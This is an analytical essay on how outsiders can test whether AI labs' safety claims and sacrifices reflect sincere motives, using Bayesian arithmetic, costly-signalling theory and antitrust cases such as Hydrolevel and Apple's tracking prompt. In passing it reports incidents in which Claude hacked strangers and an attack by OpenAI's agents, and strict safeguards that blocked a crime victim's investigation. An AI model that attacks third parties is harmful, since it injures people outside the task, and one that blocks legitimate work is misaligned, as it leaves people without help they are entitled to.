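Suppose the best policy for a lab has a 30% chance of also being the best for the world. A candid lab claims that it is both only when this is true, a biased lab claims it every time, and an outsider thinks a given lab is equally likely to be either kind. After hearing the claim, the outsider should put the chance that it is true at:

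0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 46%

The claim is still evidence, because it raises the chance that it is true from 30%. But if the lab says the same about three unrelated policies, the chance that it is biased rises to about 97%, since a candid lab would find three such coincidences in a row less than 3% of the time. The outsider would then learn almost nothing from a fourth claim.

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House resembles this pattern because it uses the threat from China to justify several requests that would be profitable for OpenAI. But the calculation is too harsh here, because the requests share a premise. If the threat is as serious as OpenAI says, all of them become more plausible.

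Lewis also distrusts a conclusion that stays the same when the reasons for it change. Anthropic kept building frontier models both when it promised to pause if necessary and after it dropped that promise. It could have thought of its argument about careless rivals back in 2023, when it had much less revenue to lose by pausing. But by 2026 it knew much more about its other reasons, such as the US government's slowness.

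An outsider can also ask what else a stated reason implies. If Anthropic has to be at the frontier to do safety research, it needs to build the most capable models, but it doesn't need to sell each one as widely and quickly as possible. Holding Mythos back fits this reason well, while releasing Opus 5.5 to counter a rival's success fits it less well unless the research depends on the income.

### When interest is a weak objection

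An argument can be right even if the company making it benefits from it. The plaintiffs in the accident case favoured the motorcyclist because of their role, but the judge did make the driver pay.

A speaker's self-interest matters more when others can't easily check the claim. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan had a commercial reason to oppose a limit on perplexity, but his motives hardly matter because anyone can compare the scores of OpenAI's models with their abilities. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking those decisions, so Anthropic's interest is a good reason to doubt them.

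Convergence can also be deliberate. An engineer who wants to reduce road deaths might start a company that makes brakes, where her work would both save lives and earn money. Anthropic could make a similar argument about selling reliable AI to businesses. If choosing the right business raised the chance of convergence from 30% to 80%, a candid lab would claim convergence three times in a row about half the time. The outsider's estimate of the probability that the lab was biased would then be 66% instead of 97%.

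But a company can also start from its business interests and concentrate on the dangers whose remedies suit them. The order of events gives some evidence of whether those interests shaped its concerns. Anthropic's founders worried about safety before they had anything to sell, which supports their account of why they started the company. Their early worries are weaker evidence of the motives for policies that Anthropic adopted after it had billions in revenue and investors to satisfy.

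A profitable commitment may also last longer than one that depends on virtue. For example, a costly commitment might prevent 10 units of harm a year and a profitable one only 6. If the costly one has a 30% chance of ending each year, because of a new chief executive or a bad quarter, it lasts about 3.3 years on average and prevents about 33 units. If the profitable one has a 5% chance, it lasts 20 years on average and prevents 120. People who care only about results should often prefer the profitable commitment, whatever the company's motives.

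This reasoning assumes that the commitment stays profitable. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. It would have been most expensive to keep when a powerful model was nearly ready and rivals were close, which is also when the public would need it most. A profitable commitment to run routine tests might last for decades and still fail in an emergency, when acting on the results would cost billions.

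### Critics with interests of their own

Investors in a trailing lab would lose money if a safety rule delayed the lab's models. They could sincerely come to believe that the rule is regulatory capture, just as the people who wrote it could sincerely believe that it is necessary. OpenAI had a similar reason to dislike SB 53, because the bill would bind it.

Critics can be biased even without investments. Groups that warn about AI attract donors and staff who already share their fears, so agreement within such a group is also weak evidence. A commentator who has spent years accusing a company of bad faith would be embarrassed to learn that the company was right.

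A reader who discounts Anthropic's defence of its draft bill because Anthropic might profit should therefore also discount an attack on the bill by someone who has invested in a competitor. Taking a position halfway between them wouldn't be safe. Spamann points out that when two sides' predictions differ systematically, at least one side must be biased, but a reader can't tell which from the difference alone.

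## What a costly commitment shows about motive

People who don't trust a company's account of its own motives often look at what it has given up. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a company because a different kind of company would find it too expensive to copy. Even a very expensive act therefore reveals nothing if every kind of company would have paid for it.

### Spence's job market

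The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which models an employer who can't tell good workers from weaker ones before hiring them. A good worker produces 2 and a weaker one produces 1. Both can get education, which in this example makes nobody more productive. Each unit costs a good worker 0.5 and a weaker worker 1, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

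Suppose "enough" means 1.5 units. A good worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without studying. A weaker worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. Only the good workers study, so the employer's rule is right. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1 everybody studies, and above 2 nobody does.

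Education works as a signal here because it costs less productive workers more than it costs good ones. If it cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice. Good workers also pay for the signal, so raising the requirement from 1.2 units of education to 1.8 makes them poorer without giving the employer any new information.

Sincere and opportunistic AI labs differ in how much they mind harm to other people. Suppose a precaution would spare the public 400 in harm, and that a sincere lab counts half of that as its own loss while an opportunistic lab counts 5%. The precaution is worth 200 to the sincere lab and 20 to the opportunistic one, so at a cost of 100 only the sincere lab adopts it. At a cost of 10 both would, and at 300 neither would. A lab that refuses a ruinously expensive precaution may therefore still be sincere. If a lab spends 100 on a precaution that protects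 nobody, it presumably wanted something else, such as publicity.

Even a perfect signal would show only what the company is willing to make sacrifices for, and a lab whose leaders have talked themselves into a convenient belief can make real sacrifices for it.

### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI, for policymakers who have to judge what companies and foreign governments intend. It takes its four kinds of cost from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations.

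| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example from an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model |
| Sunk cost | At the start, for good | Building a testing facility |
| Installment cost | For as long as the commitment lasts | Sales lost each year by refusing some customers |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may get the money back | Interpretability research that also improves products |

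An opportunist can most easily copy a reducible cost, because it expects to recover the money later. Installment costs, which are paid over time, are harder to fake but easy to stop. For example, InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will join them. The cost to Anthropic lasts only until they return to their old jobs.

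A promise binds a company only if somebody can detect when it is broken and punish the company. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Only Anthropic's leaders know what they believe, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had broken this promise.

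A company may face little penalty for breaking even a checkable promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, its policy included thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". The company faced some criticism for the change but no formal penalty.

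*Decoding Intentions* also compared OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until another company released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues thought the delay was the better signal. The system card was useful to researchers, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors, which overshadowed the card. According to NDTV, Amodei has since said that Anthropic had an early Claude in 2022, kept it back to avoid starting a race, and lost its lead as a result.

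A weak point in the comparison is that the paper assumes the motive the signal was supposed to reveal. It counts Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost and says the company wanted to promote industry norms, not to win market share later. Anthropic may also have thought it was giving up much less than it seems in hindsight, because in 2022 nobody had seen a chatbot attract 100 million users.

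Labs care a great deal about how outsiders judge their signals. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her for it and told colleagues the paper was dangerous to the company, especially during a federal investigation. A few weeks later she and three other directors dismissed him, though he soon returned. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner told an interviewer matters had come to a head after the paper appeared.

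### How far a costly policy moves the estimate

Suppose an outsider starts by giving a company a 50% chance of being sincere. A sincere company would adopt some profitable safety policy 90% of the time, and an opportunist would adopt it 80% of the time. After seeing the company adopt it, the outsider should put the chance of sincerity at:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Now suppose the policy is costly, so that a sincere company would adopt it only 60% of the time and an opportunist 10%. The same calculation gives an 86% chance that a company that adopts it is sincere.

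| Policy | Sincere company adopts | Opportunist adopts | Chance of sincerity if it adopts | Chance of sincerity if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an opportunist would adopt the policy 10% of the time. If the company had a hidden reason to adopt it, that figure might be 30%, and the estimate that the company is sincere would be 67% instead of 86%. The estimate also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Under the original 10% assumption, someone who started with a 20% estimate would reach only 60% after seeing the policy adopted, so two reasonable people can see the same sacrifice and still disagree about the company's motive.

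It is harder to rule out a company that accepts losses now so that it can gain more by breaking its commitment later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. One difficulty is that the potential gain could be so large that an aggressive country might accept large losses now, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. A lab that expects to earn trillions from advanced AI could likewise spend a few hundred million dollars to be trusted until then. The comparison isn't exact, because companies answer to courts and competitors that a dominant country might be able to ignore.

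Patell and Guest also point out that a signal may go out of date because the people in charge change, or change their minds. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and released it in stages. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Amodei led the team that built the model, and the decision to withhold it came from a policy team run by Jack Clark. Both men later co-founded Anthropic, so the decision is weaker evidence about OpenAI after they left than about OpenAI in 2019. Anthropic has seen a similar change on a smaller scale. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the 2026 changes to the scaling policy, wasn't there when Anthropic made the original promises, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

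### Five questions to ask

Accepting a cost is evidence of a company's motives only if the company expected the cost and had a choice. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models from June 12 to June 30, 2026. Anthropic presumably lost sales, but because it had no choice, the loss isn't evidence of its motives. The best evidence that a company foresaw a cost dates from before the outcome, such as Hegseth's public ultimatum in the Pentagon dispute. Even a company that foresaw the cost may also have foreseen a benefit that it never mentioned.

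When events remove the benefit to a company, outsiders can sometimes see whether it would have acted without it. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude once OpenAI was no longer buying Windsurf, which suggests that the takeover had mattered to the decision to cut access. Usually this comparison isn't possible. A company may also have two reasons that are each enough, profit and safety, in which case it would have acted even if either one had been absent.

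One test of a company's motive is whether it keeps a safety policy when its interests change. A promise can attract staff and goodwill for years before it requires a sacrifice, and an opportunistic company would drop it at that point. Mowshowitz thinks that when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, it broke promises people had relied on, although he thanked the company for admitting this in advance. But a company can also change a policy because it has learned something. And keeping a policy that hasn't yet required a sacrifice is not evidence of sincerity, because an opportunistic company would keep it too.

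One test of a company's motive is whether it applies the policy it advocates to itself. InfoCom points out that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The gap counts against Anthropic, but a sincere lab might also choose a short wait until there was a law, because it would lose far more by waiting 90 days alone than if its rivals waited too. Passing the test can also be weak evidence of sincerity, because a company loses little by accepting a rule it already meets.

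Whether a company shares a safety advantage can be evidence of its motive. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point seat belt in the late 1950s. Volvo patented it and let other carmakers use it for free, although it could have charged them or tried to keep the belt exclusive to its own cars. A company that gives away a safety feature customers want can lose much of its profit.

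Volvo also benefited from sharing its seat belt design, because it became known as the company that gave it away. An AI lab sometimes has good reason not to share test results, since publishing exactly how a model fails a test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

A more basic problem is that a signal can be fake because the sacrifice never happened. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. A lab can announce a delay to a model that wasn't ready anyway, so all five questions depend on someone first checking that the sacrifice took place.

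### Calvin's nine criticisms

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19, 2026 that Anthropic's answers about its leaked draft bill were "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied two days later. In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin was asking what Anthropic even is, and had nine complaints about the company.

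Anthropic had a team designing its own chips and had made deals for $500 billion of computing power. It said that Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks, and it was spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei defended this as ordinary business that had started before he called for a slowdown.

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and also published a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law. Calvin objected that the framework placed no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

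The other three were more recent:

- a letter to Congress that blamed "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers, which Anthropic later walked back;
- the comment "you can't do safety from second place", which followed a White House agreement on superintelligence;
- the draft bill itself.

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these better and took responsibility. As Mowshowitz reads him, Amodei also thinks the right number of such mistakes isn't zero.

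The business items are weak evidence of motive, because a sincere company that believed it had to stay at the frontier would need chips and computing power as much as a greedy one. Amodei's defence of these items will weaken with time, though, because any new spending on faster AI research after September will come from a company whose chief executive has said AI is advancing too fast.

Calvin's complaint about the scaling policy is the strongest evidence about motive, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as the promise was becoming expensive. The remark about second place is also awkward for Anthropic, which uses it to justify staying in front. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei has since admitted that a lab can lead a race to the top from second place or joint first.

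Anthropic has moved closer to Calvin's position on the draft bill. InfoCom reports that by November 30 Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The new position doesn't show whether Anthropic sincerely corrected its view or backed down under criticism.

### Checking Amodei's list

Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list. He also said that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision, and doing so isn't hard.

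| Decision | Evidence of a cost | Possible ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53 | Attacks from the White House | Making rivals catch up |
| Strict biological safeguards | Rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic | Avoiding lawsuits |
| Holding back Mythos | Four months without general sales | Short of chips; harder to distil |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political risk only | Publicity |
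| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and much more at risk | A reputation for principle |
| Supporting export controls | Friction with Nvidia | Weaker Chinese rivals |
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | Revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Less distillation |
| Publishing detailed reports on models | Staff time and criticism | Trust from customers |
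| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Probably tens of billions of dollars | Goodwill before the share sale |

Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. The company could have foreseen the danger, since it had already angered the White House by opposing a ban on state AI laws. But Amodei answered Sacks's attack with a long statement about how much he and President Trump agreed on. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, he treated the political damage as a "reducible cost" and tried to undo some of it.

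There is no published figure for what the biological safeguards cost. Amodei told Calvin that biologists joke about them, and that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A cybersecurity case shows how strict safeguards can lose a customer. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents when the safeguards on a commercial model, probably Claude Fable 5, blocked its work, so it switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download. The public lost something too, because the safeguards stopped the victim of a crime from using the model to investigate it.

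A detail in Constantin's article supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos. Anthropic had the model in February, and in October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So Anthropic was roughly eight months ahead in that ability and kept the model from general sale for four of those months. But the comparison covers only one ability, and OpenAI was a closer competitor.

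Supporting export controls seems to have cost Anthropic much less. Amodei's feud with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was public by August 2025, when Amodei accused his critics of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). But Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so the feud can't have done much damage to the companies' relationship. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with still supporting the controls after OpenAI stopped, which is some evidence in its favor on the third question.

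The gift of stock is the largest sum. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* puts Anthropic's spring valuation at $900 billion, so if the gift is 5% of the company, it was worth $45 billion. Hardly anyone would pay that much for good publicity. But the gift doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay or restrict anything, so the company could still be reckless with its models.

That leaves the Pentagon dispute, Mythos and the ownership rule as the best evidence on the list. In each case Anthropic could foresee much of the cost and gave up business that a purely commercial company would have wanted. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also attributes the Pentagon clash partly to a real disagreement about how to deal with unreliable models, which fits Anthropic's account.

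Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, and he didn't consider any of them a "nefarious scheme". But he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If there is a 50% chance that circumstances left a company no choice, a sincere company would adopt the costly policy 80% of the time instead of 60%, and an opportunist 55% instead of 10%. The estimated probability that the company is sincere would then fall from 86% to 59%. Mowshowitz didn't say which decisions he had in mind, so it is unclear which ones need this correction.

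### Nine sacrifices out of how many?

The decisions on Amodei's list aren't independent evidence of sincerity, because an opportunist with a long-term plan might make all of them. Suppose one opportunist in ten has such a plan and would make all nine sacrifices, and 60% of sincere companies would do the same. The whole list then raises the estimated probability of sincerity to 86%, the same as a single decision that is six times as likely from a sincere company as from an opportunist. Nine independent decisions of that kind would make the odds of sincerity about ten million to one.

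Amodei also chose what went on the list. Suppose a lab faces 40 decisions a year in which safety and profit conflict. A sincere lab chooses safety in 60% of them, while an opportunistic lab does so in the 25% where the law or its reputation requires it. The sincere lab will have made about 24 sacrifices and the opportunistic lab about 10, so either can publish a list of nine.

Calvin's list has the same problem. The sincere lab chose profit about 16 times, so a diligent critic could easily find nine of those choices. A fairer test would fix the list of decisions before anyone knew how they turned out. For example, an evaluator inside the company could record each proposal to delay or restrict a model and publish how many the company accepted.

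### OpenAI under the same questions

OpenAI also says it has made sacrifices for safety. Its main examples, both from 2026, are pausing the training of its most capable models and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI must have foreseen that a pause would help its rivals. It is harder to argue that OpenAI would have acted without a benefit to itself, because it had business reasons for both decisions. If an opportunistic company would have shelved the model 50% of the time and a sincere one 80% of the time, the decision to shelve it raises a 50% estimate that OpenAI was sincere to about 62%.

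Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she said that pacing the frontier means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Her praise carries some weight because she once voted to dismiss Altman. But it concerns whether the pause was good, and a lab that paused because it had to would meet her definition without revealing much about its motives.

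Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a mixed record when its interests change. It dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk. In 2025 it warned lawmakers about SB 53, but in 2026 it endorsed a stricter Illinois law, SB 315. Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law too, and Transformer takes this as a sign that neither company expects it to be a heavy burden, so the endorsements shouldn't be counted as sacrifices.

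OpenAI's position on Chinese models has also changed. In March 2025 it suggested keeping some of them out of data centres in friendly countries. In July 2026, when the government was considering curbs on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, OpenAI signed Huang's letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier proposal may have covered only models with particular faults. Anthropic was the only major frontier lab that didn't sign, and it had a commercial reason not to, since free models compete with Claude.

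OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead on outside evaluators. Altman called giving them employee-level access a "great idea" and wrote "We will do the same", according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. Copying a rival's commitment is weaker evidence about motive than making it first, because once the rival has committed, refusing would look bad.

The closest thing either company has to Volvo's patent may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments to teach a model how to behave. Researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, and at DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety research. Chatbot makers later adopted it widely, and it helped OpenAI's competitors build chatbots that people wanted to use. But OpenAI gave up little by sharing it at the time, because it had no product to protect.

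Axios reports that several people responsible for safety at OpenAI have left recently, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The pause in August may therefore be weaker evidence of how the company will treat its next dangerous model. Anthropic's future conduct is similarly uncertain, because it made all nine decisions on Amodei's list before it had public shareholders.

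## How courts and regulators test a protective reason

In disputes about competition, judges and regulators mostly look at what a measure does and whether a milder one would have been enough. A court deciding whether a company may shut out a competitor in the name of safety can't wait ten years to see whether the company keeps its word. Judges do sometimes rule on motive in other disputes, as Rita Lin did when she wrote that the Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting Anthropic appeared pretextual.

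American antitrust law, which protects competition, rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890. The Act's first section bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to it. A business that wins an antitrust suit for damages collects three times its loss.

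### Engineers who wouldn't quote a price

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who designed bridges, offices and factories for clients. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, and could discuss fees only afterwards. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

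The US government sued in 1972. The Society replied that engineers who had to bid low would do inferior work, leaving the public with wasteful or dangerous buildings. The argument had some merit. Engineering fees were about 5% of construction costs, so if bidding cut fees by a fifth, the client would save 1% of the total. If the cheaper design made the rest of the project just over 1% more expensive, that saving would disappear, even if nobody got hurt.

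In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the trial court had not examined whether competitive bidding led to unsafe work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it didn't have to. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only how an agreement affects competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public. The Society's defence also counted against it, since its ban on competitive bidding could improve safety only by keeping fees up. The Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An exception for everything dangerous would also cover cars, drugs and aircraft parts, and would leave little of the law in force.

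Any engineer could still decide alone not to discuss a price before understanding the project. The Society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, or ask Congress for an exemption. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society recommended.

According to a footnote in the judgment, until 1968 the Society let members bid on price in foreign countries where local law or practice required it. An engineer who thought that bidding endangered lives should have worried about foreign lives too. The Court didn't rely on this point, but an outsider looking for a convenient motive would want to know about such an exception.

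### A boiler code used against a competitor

If the water in a heating boiler falls too low, the boiler can explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel. For decades, McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for these devices. In the mid-1960s a small competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff that waited briefly before acting, so that ordinary surging and bubbling wouldn't shut the boiler down.

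In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler safety code, which 46 states had adopted. James and the committee's chairman helped write a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply.

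The answer said that with a delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed it without checking whether it was accurate. The answer was misleading, because a delayed cutoff can be safe if the installer mounts it high enough. For example, if the water falls one millimetre a second and the delay lasts ten seconds, the device needs to be at least ten millimetres above the danger line.

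McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that it had not meant to prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. ASME later investigated and commended James for being "forthright", without discovering that he had helped write the original letter. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

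In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the society (ASME) liable for what its volunteers had done in its name. ASME argued that it should be liable only if the volunteers had meant to benefit it. The Court answered that the damage to competition was the same whether or not they had meant to benefit ASME, and that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers. ASME had already introduced new procedures in response to the lawsuit.

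This case has good evidence of motive, of a kind outsiders rarely see. In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in the company's favour, and credited this strategy with helping it to win more than 70% of the market. Even without the memo, the origin of ASME's answer was suspicious, because James, a competitor's executive, had helped to write the question, and the chairman who worked on it with him had then drafted the answer. But James's part in the question became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

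### Packing a meeting

The steel companies in the third case had a more respectable safety argument. Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit, which in 1980 were nearly all steel. A company named Indian Head had begun to offer plastic conduit, which bent more easily and cost less to install. But there was scientific reason to worry that it might give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire.

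The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments copied into law. Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the code. An expert panel agreed, leaving the decision to a vote at the association's annual meeting. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife.

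Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell these voters when to vote. None of the voters spoke at the meeting to explain their objections to plastic. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390 and would have passed easily without their votes.

A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still found Allied liable, because the company had subverted the association's process, harmed competition and chosen means that weren't the least restrictive available. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which was tripled by law to $11.4 million. The association later approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The 1984 code suggests that a narrower restriction could have dealt with the danger in tall buildings.

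Allied argued that it was really trying to influence legislation, because so many governments copied the code. Companies that lobby a government for a law against their competitors are immune from antitrust claims over that lobbying. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this immunity to railways that had run a deceptive publicity campaign against trucking companies. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a majority of the Court refused to extend it to companies that vote on a private body's standard in which they have an economic interest. Allied could lobby legislators or present evidence to the association, but it risked liability if it packed the association's meeting with its own voters.

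In both cases the kind of action mattered more than the motive. The railways were not held liable, although their main purpose was to hurt a competitor. Allied lost even though it partly believed its safety claims.

### Apple's tracking prompt

European competition authorities have recently had to judge a protective measure by a single powerful company. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which makes other companies' apps ask iPhone and iPad users for permission before tracking them for targeted advertising. Several groups of advertisers and publishers complained to the French competition authority. They had an obvious interest in more tracking, while Apple had an obvious interest in less tracking by other companies.

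France fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over the prompt that asks users whether an app may track them. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, protecting privacy was a legitimate aim and Apple could demand more than the law required, but its method was neither necessary nor proportionate. The prompt didn't meet the requirements of French privacy law, so apps had to show a second request of their own. As a result, users had to consent twice to allow tracking, although a single refusal was enough to block it.

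If 60% of users would accept each request, and their answers to the two were unrelated, only 36% would accept both. In practice, someone who accepts the first is more likely to accept the second, so the loss would be smaller, but a second request can only reduce the number who agree. The authority found that the second request hurt small publishers most, because large platforms had plenty of their own data.

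Two further findings weakened Apple's position. France's privacy regulator advised that small changes to the prompt would remove the duplication while keeping the protection. Apple also applied less strict rules to its own apps. At first it didn't ask their users for this consent at all, and later it asked them only once.

Italy followed in December 2025 with a fine of about €98.6 million, according to *Italian regulator rules Apple's ATT feature limits competition* (Paganini, 2025). The Italian authority, AGCM (2025), also objected to the double request and found Apple's terms disproportionate. Portolano's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse* explains that Apple could collect more valuable data than other developers and so strengthen its own advertising business.

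Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine, after Apple made binding promises. The German authority's announcement, *Apple ändert Regeln für personalisierte Werbung in Apps*, points to another possible benefit for Apple. Apple often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but generally gets no share of its advertising revenue. A rule that makes advertising less profitable could therefore push developers towards charging users, which would earn Apple more.

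The advertisers wanted Germany to forbid a company as powerful as Apple from adding any privacy rules of its own that restrict other businesses. The authority took the milder view that Apple may protect privacy beyond the legal minimum but may not favour its own services in doing so. It objected that the wording and design of the prompts nudged users to accept Apple's tracking and refuse other companies'.

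Apple must make the prompts more alike within four months and let developers combine the two requests. An independent trustee will monitor the promises for seven years, and Apple will apply them in almost all EU countries, according to Digitec's *German Cartel Office forces Apple to adjust tracking protection*.

Apple has appealed against both fines, and the French court had not yet ruled on the merits in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. Apple said in a statement, reproduced in Punto Informatico's *Apple cambierà il consenso al tracciamento per le app*, that the existing prompt was clear and effective and that German data protection authorities agreed.

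A measure that restricts competitors less can be more tiresome for the users it protects. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests, and Digitec reports that developers may use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they need advertising.

### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a protective measure, although no court or regulator applied all of them as a checklist.

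| Measure | Is the aim real? | Does the measure serve it? | Would a milder one do? | Does the company treat itself alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on bidding | Court didn't decide | Court didn't examine | Perhaps a rule against deceptive bids | All members, but not always abroad |
| Letter on boiler cutoffs | Explosions were a real danger | Doubtful | Say how high to mount the device | Its own device had no delay |
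| Vote against plastic conduit | Partly, said the jury | Perhaps in tall buildings | Yes, approve it for low buildings | Steel was already approved |
| Apple's prompt | Yes | Yes, but asking twice added little | Yes, with small changes | No |

Asking whether the aim is real rules out few measures. Boilers do explode, plastic can give off fumes, and advertisers do track people. A company would naturally cite a real danger whether it was sincere or looking for a pretext.

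A milder alternative is stronger evidence about the company's motive. If it would protect people equally well and hurt competitors less, the protective reason can't explain why the company chose the harsher version. The explanation might be carelessness, the cost of changing the design, or a wish to hurt competitors. Whether the milder version would protect people equally well is harder to judge with AI than it was with conduit, because nobody yet knows how well many AI safety measures work. A lab can often say in good faith that it isn't sure the milder one is enough.

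Unequal treatment is easier to see, since an outsider can compare two prompts without knowing the designers' intentions. But the comparison can mislead when the company's own activity differs from other companies'. Apple argued that its apps use data from its own services rather than following people across other companies' apps. The German authority accepted that this justified some of the differences between the prompts, but not all.

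### An economist's test and a trade lawyer's test

Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed a two-step test for contracts with suppliers or customers that shut out a competitor. The test does not depend on the company's motive. The first step is to ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, the second is to ask whether this lets the company raise its own price above the competitive level.

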